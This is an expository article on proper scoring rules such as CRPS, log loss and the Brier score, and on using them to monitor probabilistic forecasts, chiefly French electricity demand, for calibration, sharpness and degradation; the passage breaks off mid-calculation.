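# Proper scoring rules as monitors of degrading probabilistic forecasts

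## Probabilistic forecasts and the ways they degrade

A proper scoring rule is a function that grades a probabilistic forecast against the outcome that followed. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), meteorologists devised the first such rules around 1950 to summarise forecasters' performance, and economists later used them to elicit people's honest beliefs. Scoring rules can also be used to monitor a forecasting model in use. Such a model keeps issuing forecasts for months or years after it was last fitted, even as conditions change from those it was fitted to. A running record of its scores is one way to notice that the forecasts have got worse.

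### One forecast, from issue to score

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so the French grid operator RTE and the companies that sell power need to estimate demand a day ahead. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) describes a forecaster for this job. The forecaster adds up smooth effects of the calendar, temperature and cloud cover, and revises their weights as new demand figures arrive. EDF, the main French electricity provider, has used additive models of this kind as its lead forecasting tool. For each time of the following day, the forecaster produces a normal distribution for demand with its own mean and standard deviation.

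The numbers in this example are invented but realistic in size. On Monday evening the model issues a forecast for 7 pm on Tuesday, with a mean of 60,000 megawatts (MW) and a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. On Tuesday the meters record 61,200 MW, and the computer scores the stored forecast against that reading.

One common score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function at the outcome, integrated over all values. Here it is 748 MW. Another, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the outcome. Here it is 1.64, with demand in gigawatts. Lower is better for both. If demand had been exactly 60,000 MW, the scores would have been 234 MW and 0.92. The CRPS would still have been above zero because the forecast also assigned probability to other values. Both scores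 are strictly proper, meaning that their expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution.

An operator can learn almost nothing about the model from a single score, because outcomes 1.2 standard deviations from the mean are common even when the forecasts are good. The operator needs the average score over many hours to judge the model.

### Calibration, sharpness and the PIT

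A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, issued before the outcome is known. The outcome is the value later recorded. Tuesday's forecast puts a 5% probability on demand above 61,645 MW, so the operator can set reserves against that figure, which a point forecast of 60,000 MW would not allow. Decisions about retail stock also require a distribution or a set of its quantiles, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon’s forecasting algorithm*, which describes an early add-on that built distributions from past errors but calibrated them poorly.

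Forecasts are calibrated when events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply. Tuesday's central 90% interval runs from 58,355 to 61,645 MW. Over 1,000 hours with 90% intervals like this one, about 900 outcomes should fall inside their intervals, and if only 730 do, the forecasts are not calibrated. Checking calibration requires both forecasts and outcomes.

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, and it depends on the forecast alone. Tuesday's 90% interval is 3,290 MW wide. With a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, the interval would be twice as wide and the forecast half as sharp. Sharpness is useful only if the forecast is also calibrated. Calibration alone is not worth much either, because, as Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) point out in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, a forecaster who always issues a huge, vague interval can be perfectly calibrated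 and nearly useless.

The probability integral transform (PIT) turns each pair of forecast and outcome into a number between 0 and 1, the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome. A normal distribution has 88.5% of its probability below the point 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so Tuesday's PIT is 0.885. When the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values spread evenly, with about 100 of every 1,000 in each tenth of the range. According to *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), a U-shaped histogram of PIT values often means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump that they are too wide, and a triangle that they are biased to one side.

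The PIT needs a small adjustment for counts, since their cumulative probability moves in jumps. Suppose a shop forecasts a 50% chance of no sales of a product, a 30% chance of one sale and a 20% chance of more. If one unit sells, the PIT as defined in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) is a random draw between 0.5 and 0.8.

### What goes wrong, and where the cause lies

The simplest fault is a shifted mean, where outcomes keep falling on one side of the forecasts. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and demand averages 1,000 MW below the forecast mean with the same spread, then 84% of outcomes land below the forecast median and the PIT values average 0.24 instead of 0.5. The cause is often a real change in demand, as in two recent cases in France. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst,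 de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that models that normally err by about 1% were off by around 5% in the first weeks of the 2020 lockdown, and experts had to correct them. During the energy crisis, between October 2022 and March 2023, demand was 10.6% below the level implied by temperature, season and the habits of 2014 to 2018, according to *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023). On a 60,000 MW evening that is over 6,000 MW, or six times the standard deviation in the example. Bad input data can also shift the mean. A weather feed that reads two degrees too warm would lower every winter forecast, and fixing the feed would work better than refitting the model.

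When the spread becomes too narrow or too wide, the model itself is more often the cause. De Vilmarest and colleagues note that a normal distribution with a fixed variance is often too rigid an assumption, and they let the spread depend on holidays, the time of year and the weather. A model with a fixed spread will produce forecasts that are too narrow whenever outcomes become more volatile. If the true standard deviation grows from 1,000 to 1,500 MW and the forecasts keep their old spread, 27% of outcomes fall outside the 90% intervals.

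The spread can also become too wide when the weather forecasts fed to the model improve. If a weather service revises its system and the true scatter falls to 500 MW while the model's standard deviation stays at 1,000 MW, the intervals will be far too wide. The average CRPS would still fall from 564 to 328 MW, so an improving score does not rule out a fault. A model with the right spread would score 282 MW.

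A predictor can also stop carrying information, usually because of a problem in the data pipeline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Mismatched identifiers prevent a table join from finding some users' listening records, so the system fills their activity with zeros, and active listeners look like people about to cancel.

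A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues illustrates the effect of such a loss. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number from a standard normal distribution, representing the current state of the atmosphere, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that number as its mean and a variance of 1. An ideal forecaster knows the number, while a climatological forecaster does not and always issues the overall distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2. Both forecasters' PIT histograms were essentially flat, and their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, respectively. But the climatological intervals were 4.65 wide on average, against 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, and the average CRPS was 0.78 against 0.56. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) states that calibrated forecasts of different sharpness differ only in the information behind them.

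A deployed model that loses a predictor does worse than the climatological forecaster, at least at first. Suppose that a faulty join attaches each reading of the atmosphere to the wrong day. The model still issues forecasts with variance 1 around the reading, but the actual errors now have variance 3, and the expected CRPS rises from 0.56 to 1.03. If someone notices the poor coverage and refits the model, it will learn to ignore the useless input. The forecasts will then be calibrated and the PIT histogram flat again, and only the width of the intervals and the score will still reflect the missing information.

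Finally, a change in the mix of cases can worsen the average score even when the model is not at fault. Suppose a retailer's forecaster averages a CRPS of 2 units on household staples and 10 on novelties. With 80% staples, the overall mean is 3.6. If novelties grow to half the range, the mean rises to 6.0, even though the forecasts for each product are no worse. The model is partly at fault if novelties were rare in the training data and it never learned them well, because a model fitted to the new range could then do better. Katz, who leads a forecasting team at Airbnb, adds in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) that the product mix can shift while total demand stays flat, so the totals may give no warning.

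### Watching scores and watching inputs

Each of these faults involves the true distribution of the outcome, which nobody observes. The operator has the forecast and the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues follow the statistician Philip Dawid's prequential principle of assessing forecasts only on those pairs, regardless of where the forecasts came from.

This means a score takes very little computation. The French operator would need to keep only a mean and a standard deviation per forecast, or the 99 percentiles from which de Vilmarest and colleagues compute the CRPS, and it already measures demand. Scoring doesn't require inspecting the model, rerunning it or knowing its inputs. Katz recommends computing log loss and CRPS over a rolling window of fresh data, and considers the added burden of monitoring negligible even for millions of series. The score also responds to both calibration and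 sharpness, whereas the PIT can miss a lack of sharpness, as the climatological forecaster's flat histogram shows. An alarm on the PIT can also go off when calibration improves, because a monitor like the one in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) responds to any change in calibration.

Many teams instead monitor the model's inputs, comparing the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data, because outcomes can be slow to arrive. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, but it has the inputs immediately.

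A shift in the inputs need not hurt the forecasts. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, construct a case with two classes of points, one centred two units to the left of a line and the other two units to the right, each with unit variance. The share of the right-hand class drops from 70% to 30%. Any reasonable test on the inputs will flag a change this large, yet a classifier that splits the points at the line gets 2.3% of each class wrong both before and after the change. They conclude that an alarm should be raised when the loss rises, and not for benign shifts.

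False alarms also occur when nothing has shifted. The population stability index, a popular measure of input drift, compares how often values fall into each of a set of bins. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring runs and found that the index often raised false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 cases.

Input monitoring also misses changes that matter. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that it gives no signal when the relation between inputs and outcome changes but the inputs do not. The 2020 lockdown was close to a pure case, because closing the shops changed demand without changing the calendar or temperature inputs. (If the model had also used the previous day's demand, the inputs would have shifted the next day, but only because the outcome had become an input.) The faulty join from the simulation is another example,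 since readings attached to the wrong day have exactly the same distribution as readings attached to the right one. When the inputs do shift, the size of the shift is a poor guide to the damage. Leest and colleagues note that a failed join that blanks a whole group of columns might have little effect, while a short delay in refreshing one other column could do substantial harm.

### Staleness and harder periods

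Scores also rise when the outcome becomes harder to predict for everyone, so it helps to reserve the word "degradation" for a rise in the expected score that a better or newer model could have avoided. Staleness is degradation that happens because the world has changed since the model was fitted. The opening figure of *Temporal Generalization* (2025) illustrates staleness with a widening performance gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and a model updated every month.

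Forecasting models do not necessarily get worse with age, though. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found no general pattern of gradual decline across its 16 series of processor and memory use. Errors fluctuated from week to week, and on one machine they jumped in the first weeks, and then the data came to resemble the training period again.

A harder period looks quite similar to a degrading model on a chart of raw scores. De Vilmarest and colleagues ran their French forecaster on three weather feeds and on four ways of combining them. All seven versions did worse in 2023 than in 2024, with root mean squared errors between 11% and 17% larger. With the best single feed, the error was 1,112 MW in 2023 and 1,000 MW in 2024. If the years had come in the opposite order, the error of every version would have risen by more than a tenth, and someone monitoring it might well have blamed the model.

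2023 was probably the harder year to forecast, but seven versions of one model don't provide independent evidence of that. The energy-saving winter ran into the start of 2023, and a weakness in the demand equations that all seven versions share would have hurt them all at once.

When the true scatter of demand grows from 1,000 to 1,500 MW and the model keeps its old spread, its forecasts become too narrow and its expected CRPS rises from 564 to 874 MW. Even a perfect forecaster that knew about the extra volatility would have scored 846 MW. About 282 MW of the 310 MW rise was therefore unavoidable, and retraining could recover at most the remaining 28 MW. The operator sees only the 564 and the 874, and cannot tell from them alone how much of the rise comes from the model.

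## Why strictly proper scores reward honest uncertainty

Splitting a rise in the average score into avoidable and unavoidable parts, as in the example of growing scatter, makes sense only if no forecast has a lower expected score than the perfect one. Strictly proper scoring rules have this property. Several natural-looking alternatives lack it, and people often lose it by accident when they summarise proper scores.

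### Brier's problem and the definition

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters who know how their work will be marked may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. For forecasts stated as probabilities, Brier proposed taking the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averaging over occasions. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 this way. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who always said 30% would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the rain and no-rain terms. The version now usual for yes-or-no events keeps only one of them, which halves these numbers.)

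For the formal definition, write S(P, y) for the score of forecast P when the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the expected score of P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. A scoring rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule no forecast beats the true distribution on average, and under a strictly proper rule none ties with it either.

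Bröcker and Smith (2006) point out in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that the squared error of the forecast mean is proper but not strictly proper, since any two forecasts with the same mean get the same score however different their shapes. If the French demand model kept its mean right but doubled its standard deviation, a chart of squared errors would not show the change.

### Two proofs and a forecaster who believes 0.7

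Suppose an event happens with probability q and the forecast is p. The expected log loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The denominator is positive for any p strictly between 0 and 1, so L falls as long as p is below q and rises once p is above it. The only minimum is at p = q. (If q is exactly 0 or 1, one term disappears, and the other reaches its minimum of zero at p = q.)

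For the Brier score the expected value is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not involve the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. The table gives the expected score for each of four possible reports, calculated from that belief. The last column is a reward rather than a penalty, so higher is better there. The reward is the probability that the forecaster reported for the outcome that occurred.

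| Report | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected Brier score | Expected linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 gets the best expected score under log loss and the Brier score by reporting 0.7. Exaggerating or retreating to 50:50 makes the expected score worse. Under the linear reward, which equals the probability given to the outcome that occurs, the expected value of reporting p is 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so a forecaster who wants the reward should claim to be certain. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that the best report under this reward is 0 or 1 for every belief except exactly one half.

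We can fix the linear reward by doubling it and subtracting the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. An honest forecast then scores 0.58 on average, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of certainty.

Bröcker and Smith show that another rule for continuous outcomes is also improper. It adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean, to penalise both inaccuracy and vagueness. If demand has a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, the correct forecast receives an average penalty of 2 million MW², while a forecast with the right mean and no spread receives 1 million. The rule penalises honest uncertainty twice, through the errors and through the variance.

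### Expected score equals entropy plus divergence

The identity that monitoring rests on takes one line of algebra. Add and subtract S(Q, Q):

S(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) + [S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q)] = H(Q) + d(P, Q).

H(Q) is the entropy of the score, the expected score of a perfect forecast, and depends only on the true distribution Q. The divergence d(P, Q) is the extra expected score that results from forecasting P when the truth is Q. It can be defined for any scoring rule, but propriety guarantees that d is never negative, and strict propriety also guarantees that it is zero only when P = Q.

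For log loss, H is the Shannon entropy, −Σ q ln q, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), with both sums running over the possible outcomes. The divergence cannot be negative, however many outcomes there are, because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, and so −d = Σ q ln(p/q) ≤ Σ (p − q) ≤ 0. In the rain example, the entropy is 0.611, and the divergence is 0.154 for a report of 0.9 and 0.082 for a report of 0.5. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.154 for a report of 0.9 when the truth is 0.7, but 0.116 for a report of 0.7 when the truth is 0.9, so at these values log loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The Brier divergence is 0.04 in both cases.

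The CRPS inherits its identity from the Brier score. Pick any value x, and let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of x or less, and G(x) the true probability. The Brier score for that yes-or-no event has expected value (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)). The CRPS is the integral of these Brier scores over all x, so its divergence is

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx,

the integrated squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, and its entropy is ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this divergence is symmetric and that its square root is a true distance between distributions. (Strict propriety holds here for forecasts with a finite mean.)

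An operator's average score therefore estimates the sum of entropy and divergence, and either can change. In the example with growing scatter, 282 MW of the rise was an unavoidable increase in entropy, and the other 28 MW was divergence. When the weather feed improved and the model kept its old spread, entropy fell by 282 MW, which hid a 46 MW rise in divergence.

In a real stream, each hour has its own true distribution Q. Waghmare and Ziegel state as a theorem that a scoring rule is proper exactly when the average score over all situations is lowest for the forecaster who issues the correct conditional distribution in each one. An operator can therefore average scores over quiet Sundays and cold Monday evenings without losing this guarantee.

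The "true distribution" still depends on what information one counts. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster's average CRPS was 0.22 above the ideal forecaster's. That gap was divergence relative to what the ideal forecaster knew. But if one counts only the long-run record, the climatological forecaster's whole score was entropy, since nobody could have done better with that record alone. Whether an operator should count the loss of a predictor as degradation depends on whether the predictor could be recovered.

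### Concave entropies and their tangents

The entropy of a score determines almost everything about it. For yes-or-no events, take any smooth concave function H on the interval from 0 to 1 and define the score of a forecast p as

H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) if the event happens, and H(p) − pH′(p) if it does not.

The result is a proper scoring rule, and every well-behaved proper rule for such events has this form, with a small adjustment where H has a corner. Geometry explains why the rule is proper. If the event has true probability q, the expected score is H(p) + (q − p)H′(p), which is the height at q of the tangent to H at p.

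For log loss the curve is an arch with height zero at both ends and 0.693 in the middle. A forecast of 0.9 corresponds to the tangent to the arch at 0.9. The tangent's height is 0.105 at the right-hand end, where the event is certain, and 2.303 at the left-hand end, where it is impossible. These heights are the log losses if the event happens and if it doesn't. At q = 0.7 the tangent is at 0.765 and the arch is at 0.611, and the gap of 0.154 is the divergence.

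A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so the lowest tangent at q is the one that touches the curve there, which is the line for the honest forecast. If the curve bends everywhere, each tangent touches it at only one point, and the rule is strictly proper. Conversely, any proper rule produces a concave curve, because the honest forecaster's expected score at q is the minimum of a family of straight lines, and such a minimum is always concave.

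A classifier's error rate has an entropy curve with straight stretches. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at probability 0 to 0.5 at probability 0.5, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at probability 1. If an event has probability 0.7, every forecast above 0.5 has the same expected error rate, 0.3, because they all lead to the same guess. A chart of error rates would therefore stay flat if a model's forecasts for such events drifted from 0.7 to 0.95.

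Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty generates a proper score, which is the decision-maker's loss from acting on the forecast. Suppose an operator can pay 1 for protection against a loss of 5. Protection is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds 0.2. If the true probability is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.1, the operator goes unprotected and loses 1.5 on average instead of 1. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same purchase, so the score from this one decision is proper but not strictly proper.

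For yes-or-no events, a weighted sum of the losses from decisions with different thresholds is a strictly proper score, as long as every range of thresholds has some weight. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) present this result in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* and credit it to Schervish. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss puts much more weight on those near 0 and 1.

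The characterisation took decades to establish. John McCarthy stated it in a 1956 paper. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had imagined paying a weatherman according to the probabilities given and the weather that followed, and had asked which payment rules would bring out the weatherman's actual beliefs. Gleason later found an error affecting the case of only two possible weather outcomes, but McCarthy had lost interest by then.

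In 1971, L. J. Savage worked out the theory for finitely many outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory to general outcome spaces in a 2005 report that became a widely cited 2007 article. (They treat higher scores as better, the opposite of the convention here, so their entropies are convex.) Border gives the proof in about a page of the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* and calls it "surprisingly easy".

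### What propriety means for a frozen model

This history is about people who might report forecasts they don't believe. A deployed model has no beliefs to hide and nothing to gain, so why does propriety matter for monitoring one?

Bröcker and Smith argue that whether a score is proper depends only on the score, not on who or what issues the forecast. An improper score can rank a wrong forecast above the right one even when the outcomes come from the right one, so it could improve as the model got worse. Suppose a model gives a 0.7 chance to events that happen 70% of the time, and then a software fault starts rounding every forecast to 0 or 1. The average linear reward would rise from 0.58 to 0.70. Average log loss would become infinite the first time an event forecast as certain failed to happen.

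The people who maintain a model can also reintroduce the incentive to misreport. If they tune versions of it against an improper score and keep the best-scoring one, they select for the same distorted probabilities that a dishonest forecaster would report to improve the score.

A strictly proper score favors the honest forecast on average, but in a single case a wrong forecast often scores better. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 gets a better log loss than the honest forecast whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and a much worse one the other 30%. Over 10 independent events, the 0.9 forecaster still has the better total score about 15% of the time, and over 100 events about 0.5% of the time.

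### Scoring only the cases that turned out badly

Proper scores can lose their propriety after the scoring is done, most commonly when people look only at cases with striking outcomes. For example, a supermarket might check its demand forecasts only on days when strawberries sold out by midday. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain that if people evaluate forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

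Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes in two steps so that, overall, they followed a standard normal distribution. A perfect forecaster knew the result of the first step, an unconditional forecaster always issued the standard normal distribution, and an "extremist" shifted the perfect forecast up by 2.5. They averaged the scores over all cases, then over only the cases where the outcome exceeded 1.64, the top 5%.

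| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster, but it looks like the best one in the selected cases. The effect was strong because the outcomes were hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the first step account for most of the variation, the perfect forecaster ranked first even in the extreme cases.

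The reversal occurs because keeping only some outcomes multiplies each score by a weight that depends on the outcome. The expected weighted score is then proportional to the ordinary expected score under a reweighted distribution, whose density is proportional to the true density times the weight. A proper rule therefore rewards the forecaster who issues that reweighted distribution, which here has no probability below 1.64.

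The same problem arises when an operator monitors a model by reviewing only incidents. Suppose the French model is perfectly calibrated with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and a review covers only the hours in which demand exceeded the forecast's 95th percentile. The average CRPS in those hours will be about 1,520 MW, against 564 MW overall, so every such review will make the model look badly degraded.

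*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that merely grouping pairs of forecasts and outcomes by the size of the outcome biases the evaluation. If a report splits a year of calibrated retail forecasts into high-sales and low-sales days, the forecasts will look too low on the high-sales days and too high on the low-sales days.

The safest fix is to choose cases using something known before the outcome, such as the product, the hour or the forecast itself. For example, an operator who cares about high demand can score all the hours for which the model predicted high demand.

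Another option is to score every case but build the emphasis into the rule. The threshold-weighted CRPS integrates the squared gap only over the values of interest, for example those above 1.64. On the simulated data it gave the perfect forecaster 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, which puts the three back in the right order. A similar version of log loss treats everything outside the region of interest as a single event.

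With a sharp cut-off, the threshold-weighted CRPS is no longer strictly proper, because two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score. A smooth weight that is positive everywhere avoids this. The weighting may not help to detect faults in the tail either. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal forecast with a heavier-tailed rival, using a standard test of whether two mean scores differ. For thresholds far out in the tail, the test had much more power with plain log loss than with any of the weighted scores. When one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the difference in total log loss is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and by a classical theorem of Neyman and Pearson no test can beat one based on that ratio. It seems sensible to monitor with the unweighted score and keep the weighted one for reporting on extremes.

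### Dividing by a reference score

Operators often divide a model's score by that of a simple reference forecast to account for some periods being harder to forecast than others. Dividing case by case is a serious mistake because it can reward dishonest reports. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes the chance of rain is 0.7, and the reference forecast is always 0.2. The reference's Brier score is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. The average ratio of the two scores, where lower is better, is 3.77 if the forecaster honestly reports 0.7 but only 0.95 if they report 0.13. Dry days dominate the average because the reference's score is very small on them, and dividing by that score acts as another weight that depends on the outcome.

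Meteorologists usually average the scores first and then compute a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average to the reference's. This is much safer but still not quite proper in general. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the skill score keeps the original score's propriety if the reference's score is a constant fixed from other data. If the reference's score instead comes from the frequency of the event in the same sample, as is common, the denominator changes with the outcomes and propriety is lost, although the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Both Jolliffe and Stephenson and Gneiting and Raftery reject a 2004 claim by Mason that the Brier skill score is proper.

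Subtracting the reference's score avoids the problem. The reference's score on a given case doesn't depend on the model's forecast, so subtracting it shifts the expected score of every possible forecast by the same amount and doesn't change which forecast is best. A monitoring team that wants to report a percentage can compute one from the averages over a long period and base its alarms on the differences.

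### Prizes for the best score

Contests in which only the lowest total score wins break propriety even when the score is strictly proper, because contestants try to maximize their chance of finishing first instead of minimizing their expected score. If a single event has a 70% chance of happening and a rival honestly reports 0.7, also reporting 0.7 can only tie, while reporting 0.75 wins outright 70% of the time.

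Teams that promote whichever model had the best score last week can pick the wrong model if the week had few events. Suppose three models forecast ten independent events, each with a true probability of 0.7, and the models always say 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correct model has the lowest total log loss half of the time, the 0.5 model 35% of the time and the 0.9 model 15%. With 100 events, the correct model has the lowest loss 97% of the time.

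When people compete, the remedy is to pay each of them according to their own score instead of their rank. If there must be a single prize, a lottery can award it. With two entrants and a Brier score between 0 and 1, the lottery can give the first entrant a winning chance of one half plus half the amount by which the second's score exceeds the first's. This chance is linear in the first entrant's score, so honesty maximises it. Against an honest rival who also believes 0.7, a forecaster who believes 0.7 has a 50% chance of winning if they report 0.7 and a 48% chance if they report 0.9. When models compete, the remedy is to wait for enough cases and replace the current model only when the average difference in score is too large to be luck.

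## How log loss and CRPS react to the same fault

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the lowest expected score. It doesn't determine how much worse a wrong forecast scores, and strictly proper rules differ a lot in this. Some faults in an hourly forecast would show up in a chart of log loss within a day but take about a month to show up in a chart of CRPS.

### Computing log loss

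When the outcome is one of several categories, log loss is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome y. If a shop forecasts a 50% chance of no sales, 30% of one sale and 20% of more, and one unit sells, the log loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms this is 1.74 bits. An event forecast at 50% has a log loss of exactly one bit when it happens.

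For a continuous outcome, the forecast's density f replaces the probability, and log loss is −ln f(y). A density is a probability per unit of the outcome, so the score depends on the unit. Tuesday's demand forecast scored 1.64 with demand in gigawatts. In megawatts the density is 1,000 times smaller, so the score rises by ln 1,000 = 6.91 to 8.55. The change of unit adds the same constant to every model's score, so the differences between models don't change. Bosse (2026), in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, a guide to forecast evaluation software, notes that the ranking of forecasters by log loss stays the same under any monotone transformation of the outcome.

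For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, log loss is

½ ln(2π) + ln σ + z²/2, where z = (y − μ)/σ.

The ln σ term penalizes wide forecasts, and the z² term penalizes errors, measured in the forecast's standard deviations.

Some systems store only a mean and a standard deviation for each forecast. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, z² + 2 ln σ, can be computed from these and the outcome, and for normal forecasts it is twice the log loss minus a constant. According to scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, it is also proper for other distributions with a finite mean and variance, but it does not detect errors in their shape. In *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) simulated data whose spread depended on an input, then fitted a model with constant spread. On 2,000 new points, the model's mean squared error was only about 10% higher than the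 true model's (7.39 against 6.68), but its Dawid–Sebastiani score was 4.82 against 1.08.

### Computing the CRPS

The CRPS has several equivalent formulas, and which one is convenient depends on how the system stores its forecasts. The definition is an integral of Brier scores:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise.

The CRPS is also twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels α between 0 and 1. If q is the forecast's quantile at level α and y is the outcome, the quantile loss is α(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − α)(q − y) when it is below. The 90th percentile of Tuesday's forecast was 61,282 MW, and demand was 82 MW below it, so the loss at that level was 0.1 × 82 ≈ 8 MW. If demand had been 82 MW above it, the loss would have been 0.9 × 82 ≈ 74 MW.

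A third formula uses random draws. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

On Tuesday, the average distance from a draw to the outcome was 1,312 MW, and half the average distance between two draws was 564 MW. The CRPS is the difference, 748 MW. A point forecast has no spread, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. An operator can therefore compare point and probabilistic forecasts on one scale.

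For a normal forecast these expressions reduce to

σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function.

Many weather systems issue an ensemble, a set of m simulated outcomes x₁, …, xₘ, instead of a formula. The usual estimator replaces both expectations by averages over the members:

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The double sum includes m comparisons of a member with itself, and these zero distances make the second term too small and the score too high. For an ensemble drawn from the true distribution, the excess is the perfect forecast's CRPS divided by m. Dividing by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m² removes this bias, and forecasters often call the result the "fair" CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this version as an unbiased estimate when the members are independent draws, and note that sorting the members first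 makes it much faster to compute.

The correction matters for monitoring because ensemble sizes change. With 10 members drawn from the true distribution, the uncorrected CRPS is 10% too high on average, and with 50 members it is 2% too high. Going from 10 to 50 members would lower the average uncorrected score by about 7% even if the underlying distribution stayed the same.

Systems that store quantiles often use the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. It starts from central prediction intervals. An interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α gets the score

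(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and just its width if the outcome falls inside. With K such intervals and a forecast median m, the weighted interval score is

[½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (score of interval k)] / (K + ½).

Tuesday's 90% interval contained the outcome, so its score is its width, 3,290 MW. The upper end of the 50% interval was 525.5 MW below the outcome, so that interval scores 1,349 + 4 × 525.5 = 3,451 MW. Together with the median, the two intervals give a weighted interval score of 651 MW. For the same forecast, nine deciles give 820 MW and 99 percentiles give about 755 MW, close to the exact CRPS of 748 MW. Changing the set of quantiles will therefore make the score jump even if the model stays the same. The interval score is useful because it splits into penalties for width, for forecasting too high and for forecasting too low, so an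 operator can see which one grew.

### Three faults, two scores

Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal and the forecast is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The average squared error is then 1 + m², so the expected log loss is

½ ln(2π) + ln s + (1 + m²)/(2s²).

A perfect forecast has an expected log loss of 1.419. Halving the forecast's spread to 0.5 raises it to 0.919 − 0.693 + 2 = 2.226, an increase of 0.807.

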